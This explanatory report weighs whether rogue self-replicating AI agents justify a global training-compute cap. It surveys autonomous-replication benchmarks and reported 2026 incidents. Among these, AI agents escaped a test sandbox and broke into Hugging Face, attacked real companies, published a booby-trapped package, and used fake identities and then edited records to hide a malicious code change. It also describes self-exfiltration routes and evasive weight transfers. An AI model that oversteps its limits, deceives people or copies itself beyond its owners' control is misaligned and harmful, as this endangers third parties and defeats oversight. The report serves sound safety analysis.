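# Whether rogue self-replicating AI agents are dangerous enough to justify a global training-compute cap

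## What rogue self-replicating agents are and what a compute cap would limit

A rogue self-replicating AI agent is an AI system that operates outside anyone's control and runs more copies of itself on computers it rents, hacks or otherwise obtains. Researchers have worried about such agents since at least 2023. One proposed safeguard is a training-compute cap, a legal limit, ideally worldwide, on the computation anyone may use to train a single AI model. People who draft such caps are often more worried about the creation of AI far smarter than humans, so whether rogue agents alone would justify a cap is a separate question.

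In *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, Ortutay (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, thought a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on technology risks, described how an agent might get loose. It would contact a cloud provider, start running on hardware its developer does not control, and then hack more machines or find the money to rent them. "They can't unplug you," he said. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called the idea of models popping up all over the world "completely unrealistic", because the best current models need massive data centres just to run.

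Aguirre and Thickstun both discuss running a model, while a training-compute cap restricts training one. Much of the argument over the cap depends on that difference.

### Models, weights and agents

Current AI models consist mostly of numbers called weights, which record how strongly the units of an artificial neural network connect to one another. During training, developers feed the network examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output differs from the target. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), the first stage of training, which uses the most computing power, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Later stages refine the model using less computing power.

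Inference happens after training, when someone loads the finished weights onto chips and runs them to get an answer, a piece of code or a plan. A single answer takes almost no compute compared with the training run, but the model keeps using compute for as long as it works.

Once a model is trained, its weights are stored in a large file, and anyone who has the file can copy it and run the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to these "closed" models. Others release "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can download, and can't recall them afterward. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months.

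A model by itself only turns inputs into outputs. To make it an agent, developers add scaffolding, ordinary software that connects the model to tools such as a web browser or a command line. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues built four early agents with a simple design in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023). In their design, the scaffolding sends the model a goal and a list of available actions. The model writes out some reasoning and then one action, such as a command to open a file. The scaffolding runs the command, adds the result to a running record, and sends the record back to the model for the next step. This loop repeats until the task is done or the agent gets stuck.

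A working copy of an agent needs the weights, the scaffolding, and chips to run them on. An agent can therefore spread from machine to machine using only inference, without another training run.

### When an agent counts as rogue

Journalists and companies used the word "rogue" freely in 2026, and several experts objected. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and used stolen credentials to get into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI startup. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that the agent had "not gone rogue" but had cheated on the task in its instructions. Vishal Misra of Columbia University made a similar point to Ortutay and added that the test's security was extremely lax.

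Their objection is about where the goal came from, but for replication it matters more who can stop the agent. Here, a rogue agent is one that runs without any person or organisation both able and authorised to control it. This includes an agent whose copies run on strangers' servers, where the company that owns the model cannot reach them, and one run from stolen weights by a thief who can control it but has no authority to do so. An agent that hacks somebody else's system while its own weights sit on its developer's machines is dangerous, but it isn't rogue in this sense, since the developer can still switch it off.

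Sourbut (2026) draws similar distinctions in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*. He writes that AI agents had already broken into other people's systems and out of containment by October 2026, but he classes full escape and infiltrating an organisation from inside as still hypothetical. A company's own model would have to escape fully to become a rogue agent. An open-weight model would not, because somebody can use it to start an agent, give the agent some money and leave it unsupervised.

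### Autonomous replication and adaptation

Kinniment and colleagues, who worked in the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center (the team later became METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models), introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA. On their definition, an AI system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can do all of the following by itself:

- make money, for example from freelance work or cybercrime;
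- turn money or other resources into more computing power;
- install its own weights and scaffolding on new systems, and improve itself;
- recognise that a strategy is failing and try a different one.

The list leaves out escape because a definition that required the agent to break out unaided would miss models whose weights were leaked or stolen. Whoever holds those weights can train the model further to make it better at replicating.

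The definition also covers ability but not inclination. When a model in the 2023 tests refused to do something, such as writing a phishing email, the testers edited the refusal into agreement and let the run continue. A model could therefore be capable of ARA and never attempt it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists ability as one of three conditions for losing control of an AI system. The system must also tend to use its abilities against people's intentions, and someone must deploy it where it has the access to do so.

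Kinniment and colleagues argue that the ability to self-replicate makes every other risk harder to bound. A developer can reasonably guess what a model might do in an afternoon on a monitored server, but it is much harder to say what the same model might do with years of running time and thousands or millions of copies. The copies could spend their income on more copies, build themselves better scaffolding, specialise in something like bioweapons design, or possibly train more advanced successors. Even crude crimes such as blackmail and ransomware add up at that scale. This argument is mostly about how hard the danger is to bound, and it doesn't establish that a large population of copies would do any of these things, or that one could come to exist.

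Hjalmar Wijk, one of the paper's authors, later sketched a more exact threshold, offering it as a rough attempt and not an official standard. In his scenario, an agent starts in an unmonitored data centre with internet access, a machine to write and run code on, a copy of its own weights and scaffolding, and a modest sum of money. The agent meets the threshold if it can then fund and create replicas of itself, each with roughly the same starting resources, and become "plausibly resilient" to opposition. To do that, it has to earn more than it spends on its own upkeep.

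Nobody can test in a laboratory whether an agent would really amass billions of dollars or survive an international manhunt. Wijk therefore makes four simplifying assumptions:

- *Small scale is enough.* The agent only has to go from one copy to a few. The test takes it for granted that a few could become many.
- *Resilience only has to be plausible.* It is enough for the agent to show a basic ability to hide its traces, or to get computing power in several different ways, for instance from cloud companies in different countries and from hacked data centres.
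- *The world changes only moderately.* The agent has to cope with the sort of change one might expect over a year, such as a website closing or a new kind of bot check. It does not have to cope with every bank in the world demanding that customers appear in person.
- *Circumstances are favourable.* Where a realistic test would be illegal, harmful or impractical, the testers assume that things go the agent's way.

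All four make the threshold easier to reach than success in the real world. Wijk did this deliberately because he wanted a test that could rule out the danger. An agent that falls well short of the threshold is very unlikely to succeed in the real world, but one that passes might still fail there. Wijk says he isn't confident that his two routes to resilience would suffice. People who cite ARA results as proof of imminent catastrophe tend to overlook that passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it.

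### Four things that "self-replication" can mean

Much of the confusion comes from using one word for achievements of very different difficulty.

The easiest part of self-replication is copying files. An agent with access to its own weights and a connection to another machine can transfer them with ordinary commands, but the copied files do nothing until a machine runs them.

Getting a copy to run is harder. The new machine needs suitable chips with enough memory, the right software, and often code that divides the model among several chips. In one of Wijk's sample tasks, the agent must write code to run a model with 30 billion weights across eight chips, because the model is too big for any one of them. He considered this a relatively simple case. Thickstun's objection also concerns the hardware that each copy of a leading model would need.

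Rogue agents must also sustain a population. A copy breaks even when it earns enough to cover its computing costs, and it needs a surplus to pay for another copy. Whether the population grows depends on how fast copies fund new ones and how fast defenders shut them down, and a test in which an agent successfully copies itself doesn't establish either rate. In a hypothetical population of 1,000 copies, every ten copies earn enough in a week to start one more, and defenders remove 15 percent of the copies each week. The population shrinks by 5 percent a week, leaving about 70 copies after a year. If defenders remove only 5 percent a week, the population instead grows by 5 percent a week and passes 12,000 within the year.

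Those rates also won't stay fixed, because defenders learn. Cloud companies can tighten their identity checks, payment firms can close accounts, and security companies can share what the agents' traffic looks like. To last, a rogue population would have to find new methods faster than defenders block the old ones. Wijk's threshold accounts for smaller countermeasures but assumes defenders take no drastic ones, so even if an agent clearly met it, we still wouldn't know whether a rogue population could last.

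A claim that a model "replicated itself" may refer to any of these. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, describes a laboratory study in which a model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights to new servers. According to the report, as of February 2026 there was still a large gap between such demonstrations and the ability to keep running reliably despite opposition.

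### What a cap limits

A training-compute cap would limit a training run's compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that the run uses. An H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At half that speed, a thousand H100s would take a little over three weeks to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a full treaty around such a number. It prohibits training runs above a ceiling and requires approval and monitoring for runs somewhat below it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of eight proposals for international agreements, calls these limits "strict" and "regulated" thresholds; the strict ones range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes two ways to enforce a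 cap. Governments could restrict who gets access to enough chips to exceed it, or regulate the hardware itself so that large clusters do not run past the limit without authorisation.

Training is a convenient target because a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors have some hope of finding. The stronger reason to limit training is that it lets governments act before a dangerous model exists. Scher and colleagues argue that once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments have to control inference as well as training, which means much more invasive measures. If a capable rogue agent's weights are already on machines that nobody has located, a rule about training does nothing to stop it from running, so a cap has to keep the model from being made.

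A training-compute cap would not limit models that developers have already trained, including the open-weight models on many private disks. A fixed cap would also weaken over time, because the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls as methods improve, by a factor of about three a year on the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over two years. Their proposed treaty restricts some AI research for this reason.

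The case for adopting a cap on account of rogue agents turns on four questions:

1. Could a rogue population arise and last, given what it would have to earn and what defenders would do?
2. How much harm would it do, beyond the harm that people already do with AI agents under their control?
3. Would a cap prevent it, or would the dangerous models come from below the ceiling or from before the cap took effect?
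4. Would narrower measures, such as better protection of weights or identity checks at cloud companies, do as well at a lower cost?

Certainty on the first question isn't necessary, because a small chance of a very large harm can justify an expensive precaution. The third question needs a firmer answer, because a cap that doesn't reduce the danger would need some other justification, however great the danger is.

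## How an agent could get out of its owners' control

The first agent in a rogue population could get loose in four ways. A person could run an open-weight model and then give up control of it. Someone could steal or leak a closed model's weights. A model could copy its own weights out of its developer's systems. Or an agent could stray from an ordinary task without anyone stopping it. The first two could happen without any misalignment, which is a model's tendency to act against the intentions of the people who make or use it. Public worry nonetheless centres on misaligned models.

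### Letting go of an open-weight model

An agent can get out of its owner's control without any security system failing. Someone might start an agent on a rented server, give it some money and a goal such as staying in operation, and then stop supervising it, as an experiment, a stunt or an attack. An owner might also lose control by accident, for instance by losing a password or getting arrested. The agent becomes rogue once its owner can no longer stop it, or once it has copies on machines the owner doesn't know about.

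An agent that gets out of its owners' control may be following its instructions. Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) describes tests at Fudan University in which 11 of 32 models copied themselves after prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed". Better security at AI companies comes too late, and safety training offers little protection because anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away.

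People already use open models against strangers. In *Rogue AI*, Furze (2026) mentions a government in the Asia-Pacific region that lost 2,500 personnel records to a swarm of open-source agents. Furze doesn't count this as rogue AI, and a passing mention on a blog is thin evidence. If it's accurate, though, somebody was willing to use such agents against a government, and only that person's continued control kept the agents from being rogue. The model's ability limits this kind of release, because an abandoned agent that can't pay for its server stops when the money runs out.

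### Stolen or leaked weights

A closed model can get out this way only if its developer loses control of the file containing its weights. An employee could copy the file, hackers could break into the servers that hold it, or a business partner that hosts the model could mishandle it.

A stolen agent is rogue from the start, even if it fully obeys the thief, but at that stage the problem is still ordinary crime or espionage. A government that steals a leading model has good reason to keep it secret and tightly controlled. A leaker who posts the model online is more worrying for replication, because it becomes an open-weight model that anybody can use to start an agent and then abandon it. The model doesn't have to be misaligned in either case, but it could be months ahead of anything developers had released on purpose.

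Companies differ in how tightly they control access to model weights. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, a podcast episode from May 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve access, and Google DeepMind planned a similar rule. The podcast's host knew of no such protection at Meta, xAI or DeepSeek. A two-person rule helps against a dishonest employee, and equally against an AI agent working through one employee's account. It helps less against intruders who bypass the approval system.

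### A model that copies itself out

Self-exfiltration, the route most familiar from fiction, requires the most safeguards to fail in a row. The agent has to gain access to its own weights, copy that very large file out of the company without setting off an alarm, find suitable chips elsewhere and get the copy running on them.

An agent would have difficulty reaching its own weights because they are normally on a different machine from the one that runs its commands. The weights are on the developer's inference servers, where the model runs. The commands often run in a sealed-off test environment, or "sandbox", and only text passes between the two machines. An agent can therefore take over its sandbox completely and still have no access to its weights.

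A dishonest employee could steal a model by telling it to copy itself out of the developer's systems. Without such an order, the model would have to act against its developer's intentions, which requires some misalignment. That misalignment could be a lasting goal, such as continuing to exist, or something narrower. For example, an agent with a hard task and a limited computing budget might start an extra copy elsewhere simply because more computing power helps with the task.

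An agent inside an AI company could also start unauthorised copies of itself on the company's machines. According to 80,000 Hours, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) concluded that agents at the four companies it studied could probably start small deployments of this kind but would be unlikely to keep them hidden for long. Such a deployment is a borderline case of a rogue agent, because the company has the authority and the means to switch it off but has to find it first.

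### An agent that strays and isn't stopped

All the well-documented incidents of 2026 began with agents working on tasks that people had given them. Sourbut's four types of rogue activity help show how far each incident went. *Breaking in* means entering someone else's system without permission. Human criminals do this all the time, and Sourbut puts the damage from cybercrime at trillions of dollars a year, which he considers large but mostly manageable. *Breaking out* means leaving an environment built to contain the agent. In a *full escape*, the agent ends up running where its owner can't reach it. In *insider infiltration*, it works against an organisation from a position inside it.

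An agent can break out of its environment and break into a company without escaping its owners' control. If its environment already has internet access, it can break into a company without breaking out first.

#### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had first escaped from a sandbox that OpenAI was using for a test. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, and it had switched off some of the safeguards that normally block such work. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Their sandbox had no direct internet connection, but they could install software from an internal server. OpenAI (2026) said in its public statement that the models found a previously unknown flaw in that server and used it to get online. They then inferred that Hugging Face might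 host the solutions to the test, and broke in to get them.

According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The main compromise took place between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the activity on its systems. OpenAI did not notice anything suspicious on its side until 19 July. The next day it connected the activity to Hugging Face and began containment. It later deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and cut off researchers' access to it.

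The technical report also shows how many chances OpenAI had to stop this earlier:

- On 8 May, an agent in a training run received a task that depended on files it couldn't reach. It tried, and failed, to get online through the software server.
- By 26 May, other agents had succeeded. They had also begun leaving one another notes on the server, and an internal team noticed some of this at about the same time.
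- On 26 June, agents took administrator-level control of the server. A security alert the next day led responders to the test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded the server. OpenAI took it offline the following day, closed the holes it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July.
- On 8 July, agents were on the internet again. By the next day, one was getting through by way of a different flaw.

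The research prototype was in training during the weeks when the notes and the unintended internet access were available, so it may have learned that such methods work. OpenAI concedes that it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals. Agents also controlled an internal server for a week or more, which is the closest any of these cases came to insider infiltration, although the agents were looking for test answers.

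#### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs and three cases in which its Claude models got into real organisations' systems. Anthropic found a fourth case in August. Its fuller assessment in September describes a search of about 481 million transcripts that found nothing else as serious.

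These models compromised real systems without breaking out of their test environments. A testing partner had built the environments, and a configuration error left them connected to the internet, although Claude's instructions stated that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction stating that the models did not "escape".

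In each test Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The four incidents went differently:

- *Claude Opus 4.7* attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Its written reasoning recognised that the company was real, but it carried on in all four runs.
- *Claude Mythos 5* published a booby-trapped software package in a public repository. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before the repository's own security software removed it. The model used login details from one of those systems to get further into a security company.
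- *An internal research model* scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It then concluded that the target had no connection with the exercise, and stopped.
- *An early version of Claude Opus 4.6* broke into outside systems in January 2026, after it had failed to find a way to abort its task.

Anthropic changed its mind about the cause of the incidents. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had false information about where they were. By September it had concluded that misalignment played a part, because the models pursued the task recklessly and tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue. Mythos 5, for example, noted early on that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then concluded again that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems'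 clocks showed the year 2026.

The September assessment tests this by rerunning the models from points partway through the incidents, with the evidence altered. With clearer evidence that its surroundings were real, Mythos 5 admitted more often that it might do harm, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when given unambiguous proof. The research model's decision to stop also looks less reassuring, because it continued the attack in most of the reruns. Newer models did better in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5. They did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so it's hard to know what they would do to a real target.

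#### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave its agents internet access and turned off the developers' misuse filters. It wanted to measure what the models could do under the conditions a human attacker would have. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, agents went beyond the test in 10 of 122 runs and took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

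In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code, and when someone publicly challenged the change, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. By contrast, Anthropic had found no attempt at concealment in its own four incidents. The maintainer rejected the code. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. AISI found no resulting harm in the real world, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, by alert people rather than a technical barrier.

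One of the agents left public messages, accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. This gave the activity some continuity from one run to the next, though no agent copied itself. None of the agents broke out of the sandbox or tried to.

#### Whether straying takes a misaligned model

People who study these incidents disagree about how much to blame the models. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) describe their position as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities, and say the safety community has largely treated the incidents as a crisis for alignment. In *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, Higgins (2026) holds the companies responsible. Discussing later disclosures that OpenAI's agents got into Australian and US government databases, he argues that nobody seems to have restricted the agents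 from doing so.

Missing restrictions explain some of what happened. Anthropic didn't specify in its prompts which systems were off limits, and AISI never told its agents not to deceive people. But in the Hugging Face case, the agents got past network controls that OpenAI had put in place. Tasks that looked impossible are also only part of the explanation. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt made the task look unsolvable by legitimate means, but agents also strayed in runs where they had everything they needed.

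So straying does seem to involve some fairly mundane misalignment. None of the companies described a model with a goal of its own, such as freedom or survival. The models kept looking for ways to finish a task and gave too little weight to who they might hurt. Every case also depended on human mistakes, either leaving a connection open or not acting on an alarm.

### Why breaking in isn't living independently

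Throughout, the models stayed on computers that their developers or testers could turn off. The agents' code ran on Hugging Face's servers, but the models that wrote it ran at OpenAI, and the agents needed those models for every further step. Once AISI ended its runs, its agents could do nothing more.

To keep running outside its owners' control, an agent would need a working model on a machine they can't reach. The model could be a copy of the agent itself or an open-weight model that the agent installs on a hacked server and gives instructions. Using an open-weight model would spare the agent the hardest part of self-exfiltration, which is getting its own weights out. Someone or something would then have to keep paying for the machine or, if it was hacked, keep the machine's owner from noticing.

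Some agents have done small parts of this. OpenAI found that its agents had used one outside account to relay traffic and another to store data. Mythos 5 needed a phone number to register for an email address, and tried several ways of getting money to pay for the number. When these failed, it found a free email service instead. Both models were gathering resources, which is part of autonomous replication, but only to get a test answer. An agent with a task like that has little reason to keep running once it has the answer, but one with an open-ended task, such as making as much money as possible, would have a reason to keep going and to resist anyone who tried to turn it off.

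### Whether a rogue population exists now

As of December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed a self-sustaining population of rogue agents. Sourbut still classed full escape as hypothetical on 9 October, after all the incidents above had become public. At the end of October, Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, described self-replicating AI as something Anthropic warns is coming soon. Kapoor and Narayanan mention further cases that surfaced in September, in which some agents used an old wiki to communicate and others attacked a software repository, but these were also OpenAI's agents under evaluation.

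The lack of a confirmed case is better evidence against a large population of rogue agents than against a small one. Anthropic's January incident stayed unknown until August, and the company found it only by going through its own transcripts. The first two organisations it reached about the other break-ins hadn't noticed anything. With a rogue agent on a stranger's server, there may be no developer with transcripts to search. A single open-weight agent could be running right now on a prepaid machine that its creator has forgotten about. It would be rogue, but it could grow into a population only by making working copies of itself.

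## Whether AI agents can copy themselves

Since 2024, researchers have run laboratory tests of whether an AI agent can make a working copy of itself. In the early tests, they gave the agent almost everything it needed. In later ones, the agent had to break into the target machine, transfer its weights and start a copy that could do the same again. By May 2026, an open-weight model small enough to run on a single data-centre chip could do all of this on machines with planted security flaws.

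The success rates range from 0 to 100 percent, but they aren't comparable. In some tests the agent copied itself, and in others it installed a different model. Some of the "copies" ran on the target machine, while others were only scaffolding that sent queries to a model running elsewhere.

### Copying to a machine the agent can already use

Researchers at Fudan University ran the first widely reported tests. For *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), they built agents around open-weight models from Meta and Alibaba and told them to make a live, separate copy of themselves. The agents succeeded in 50 to 90 percent of trials, according to Gadget Review's *Why Your Local AI Just Learned to Self-Replicate*. The agents already had their own weights and somewhere to put them, so they only had to write code, run commands and fix errors over about 30 steps.

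OpenAI and Google had given their own flagship models the lowest risk rating for self-replication, so the Fudan claim that weaker models had already crossed a "red line" drew attention. The Fudan agents showed that they could get a copy of themselves running on an unsecured machine. This is harder than moving files, but an agent outside a test would also have to gain access to the machine.

In the Fudan group's larger test in 2025, 11 of 32 models copied themselves, including some with only 14 billion weights, so the ability wasn't confined to the leading models. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) notes that one of the successful models, Qwen2.5-32B, which has 32 billion weights, succeeded 70 percent of the time when it had direct access to the target.

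In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute tried to cover the rest of the job by splitting it into pieces. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, in *RepliBench*, set leading models 201 tasks in four areas:

- *Resource acquisition* covers getting money and computing power.
- *Weight exfiltration* covers copying a model's weights out of the place where its owner keeps them.
- *Compute replication* covers installing and starting a copy on another machine.
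- *Persistence* covers keeping access to that machine over time.

The AI Security Institute found that models did consistently well at obtaining computing power, for example at navigating a cloud company's website, but struggled to install copies of themselves and to keep their access to a machine. In one of the hard tasks, called Recursive Replication, the agent had to put copies of itself on several machines in a network, and a copy was then tested on the same task.

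Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, had a better-than-even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families of tasks. That is a fairly generous standard, because a model that succeeds in just 7 percent of its attempts meets it (1 − 0.93¹⁰ is about 0.52). An agent on a rented server may well get ten attempts at installing software, but it probably won't get ten attempts at copying model weights without setting off an alarm.

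Results on separate tasks are also weak evidence that an agent can complete the whole chain. If an agent had to get through four stages in a row, with a 50 percent chance at each, it would finish about 6 percent of the time. The institute cautioned that even success on every component task wouldn't guarantee that a model could replicate from start to finish. Someone had to run the stages together to find out.

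### Copying that nobody asked for

The Fudan agents copied themselves in response to a prompt. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested what agents do when nobody mentions copying. They put 21 models in charge of an online service on a cluster of servers and ran each model ten times per scenario. In one scenario, a surge of users slowed the service, and the agent had to bring the response time back below 50 milliseconds. It could do so by starting extra copies of its own service, and two were enough.

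The key measure was the overuse rate, the share of trials in which an agent started more copies than the task required. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both fixed the slowdown in all ten trials, but Qwen started 66 copies in total and exceeded the requirement every time, while Claude started 20 and never exceeded it. GPT-4o exceeded it only once, but its ten trials produced 38 copies, so it must have started many in that one trial. A test that recorded only whether an agent replicated would have given all three a perfect score.

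Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than half of the agents had a pronounced tendency toward uncontrolled self-replication. The load test doesn't support wording that strong, because "replication" there meant running a standard administrator's command on a cluster that the agent was supposed to be managing. An agent that starts six copies when two would be enough is wasteful, and could be expensive on a real cluster, but the copies are still where its owner can reach them.

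Variations on this test reveal more about obedience. When the instructions forbade the agents from using the cluster's resources, o4-mini started copies in 20 percent of trials, down from 90 percent, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped entirely. Claude Sonnet 4, which had looked like the most careful model, still started its two copies every time. Qwen3-32B overshot in 70 percent of trials despite the ban. The agents couldn't fix the service without using resources, so their instructions conflicted, and some agents evidently put the task first. The models in the 2026 break-ins also kept working on a task when they had reason to stop.

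Another variation added a threat of shutdown. None of the four models that faced it overshot more often than before, and o4-mini and Qwen3-32B overshot less. This does not fit well with the idea that models copy themselves to avoid being shut down. But Air and colleagues cite 2024 work by Meinke and colleagues in which leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that they would be replaced.

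### Breaking in first

Palisade Research, a group in Berkeley, tested hacking and copying together in May 2026. Air and colleagues gave an agent one prompt and then left it alone. The agent had to find a flaw in a web application on a second machine, use the flaw to get login details, copy a model and its scaffolding to that machine, and start the model there. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered requests. Each target had a single common flaw that was fairly easy to exploit, and no additional defences.

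The four open-weight models had to copy themselves. The Claude and GPT models had to install Qwen3.5-122B instead, because they couldn't copy their own weights from their developers' servers. Some models often refused the task. The published success rates exclude those runs, but the last column counts them as failures.

| Model doing the work | Model it had to install | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success without refusals | Success in all runs |
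|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | itself | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | itself | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | itself | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | itself | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
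| GPT-5.4 (Mar 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| GPT-5.1 (Nov 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 (Aug 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Leaving out the refusals is reasonable for the Qwen models, since anyone who has the weights can train refusals away. But it makes GPT-5.4 look more able to copy itself than it is in practice, because its refusals are an obstacle as long as OpenAI controls the model.

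The most quoted figure is Claude Opus 4.6's 81 percent success rate at breaking into a machine and installing a Qwen model there. Opus did not copy its own weights. This route is open to any agent that can't reach its own weights, but the next generation would then be Qwen agents, which succeed much less often. Opus's skill would contribute to further spread only if Opus kept doing the installing from its developer's servers, where the developer can switch it off.

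The 33 percent for Qwen3.6-27B matters more for a rogue population. This model ran on one A100, a data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, so Thickstun's objection that the best models need massive data centres just to run doesn't apply to it. But it is much weaker than the best models, and a model that can copy itself onto an easy target may not be good at anything else.

Many of the failures came after the break-in. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the target in 64 percent of the runs in which it didn't refuse. It then passed the copying to a second agent, which found the model's files in only 26 percent of runs. Qwen3.5-35B gained control in 36 percent of its 25 runs and never produced a working copy. Its successor of the same size, Qwen3.6-35B, gained control in 81 percent of its 31 runs and produced four copies. The difference in copies could be due to chance, but the difference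 in how often the two models gained control is too large for that.

Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make another copy. They saved each successful copy of Qwen3.5-122B and had it attack a new machine with a different kind of flaw. The success rate was 19 percent on the first machine, 9 percent on the second and 6 percent on the third. If each agent in such a chain had one attempt, about one chain in a thousand would get through all three machines.

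The researchers then moved from the laboratory's simulated machines to four rented ones in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They started Qwen3.6-27B on the first machine with a single prompt. It broke into the second, installed a copy of itself, passed on the prompt and launched the copy. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the next copy did the same to the fourth. The sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human help. One unbroken chain shows that this can happen, but not how often. If each attempt succeeded one time in three, three successes in a row would happen about 4 percent of the time. The researchers had also arranged the addresses so that each agent found its next target under the same name and didn't have to search for it.

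In some runs, instead of sending the weights itself, the agent worked out that the same model was available on Hugging Face and had the target download it from there. Nobody had suggested this, and Opus 4.6 did it most often. Gadget Review points out that a company would quickly notice a 100-gigabyte transfer on its network. A download from Hugging Face is just as large, but because the site is popular, it looks more like something an employee might do.

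### Spreading through a network

In Palisade's test, each agent had one target. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) released an agent into a whole network and let it choose its targets. The team, from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, Cambridge and the software company ServiceNow, built the agent as a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so patching the flaws they use stops it. This one used an open-weight model from 2025 to work out a new attack for each machine it attacked.

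The network imitated a company's and had 33 machines, which ran Linux, Windows or the software of small connected devices. The researchers ran the worm 15 times for seven days each. On average, it identified the flaws on 31.3 machines, gained administrator control of 23.1 and started a copy of itself on 20.4, or 62 percent of the network. The copies reached five generations on average, and seven in two runs.

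A single attempt on a machine was much less reliable than that. The worm found the right flaw in about 80 percent of attempts. Once it had found the flaw, it got control of the machine about 53 percent of the time, and once it had control, it started a copy 88 percent of the time. Each rate applies only to attempts that got through the stage before, so they multiply:

0.80 × 0.53 × 0.88 ≈ 0.37

An attempt therefore had roughly a 37 percent chance of ending in a new copy. Guan and colleagues also give a 44 percent success rate for getting control "over all attempts". This figure seems to restate the earlier results, counting from the start, since 0.82 × 0.53 is about 0.43.

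The worm got from 37 percent to 62 percent by retrying. Its copies on different machines kept attacking targets that had held out, each in a slightly different way. If all the machines had been equally difficult, five attempts on each would have taken about 90 percent of the network. The worm took much less than that in a week, so some machines must have been much harder for it than others.

Growth was roughly linear at first and then slowed, whereas it would have accelerated if every copy had kept making new copies at a steady rate. Thirty-three machines are too few to show how such a worm would grow on a larger network. WannaCry, a conventional worm, hit hundreds of thousands of computers within days in 2017, while the AI worm took a week to reach about 20. The AI worm's advantage is that it can keep spreading after someone patches a flaw it has been using.

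That advantage extended to flaws that became public after the model's training had ended. The researchers added three machines with such flaws, which were made public in April and May 2026. The worm could look up public advisories as it ran, and it used them to take control in 41 of 67 attempts.

#### What the worm's copies consisted of

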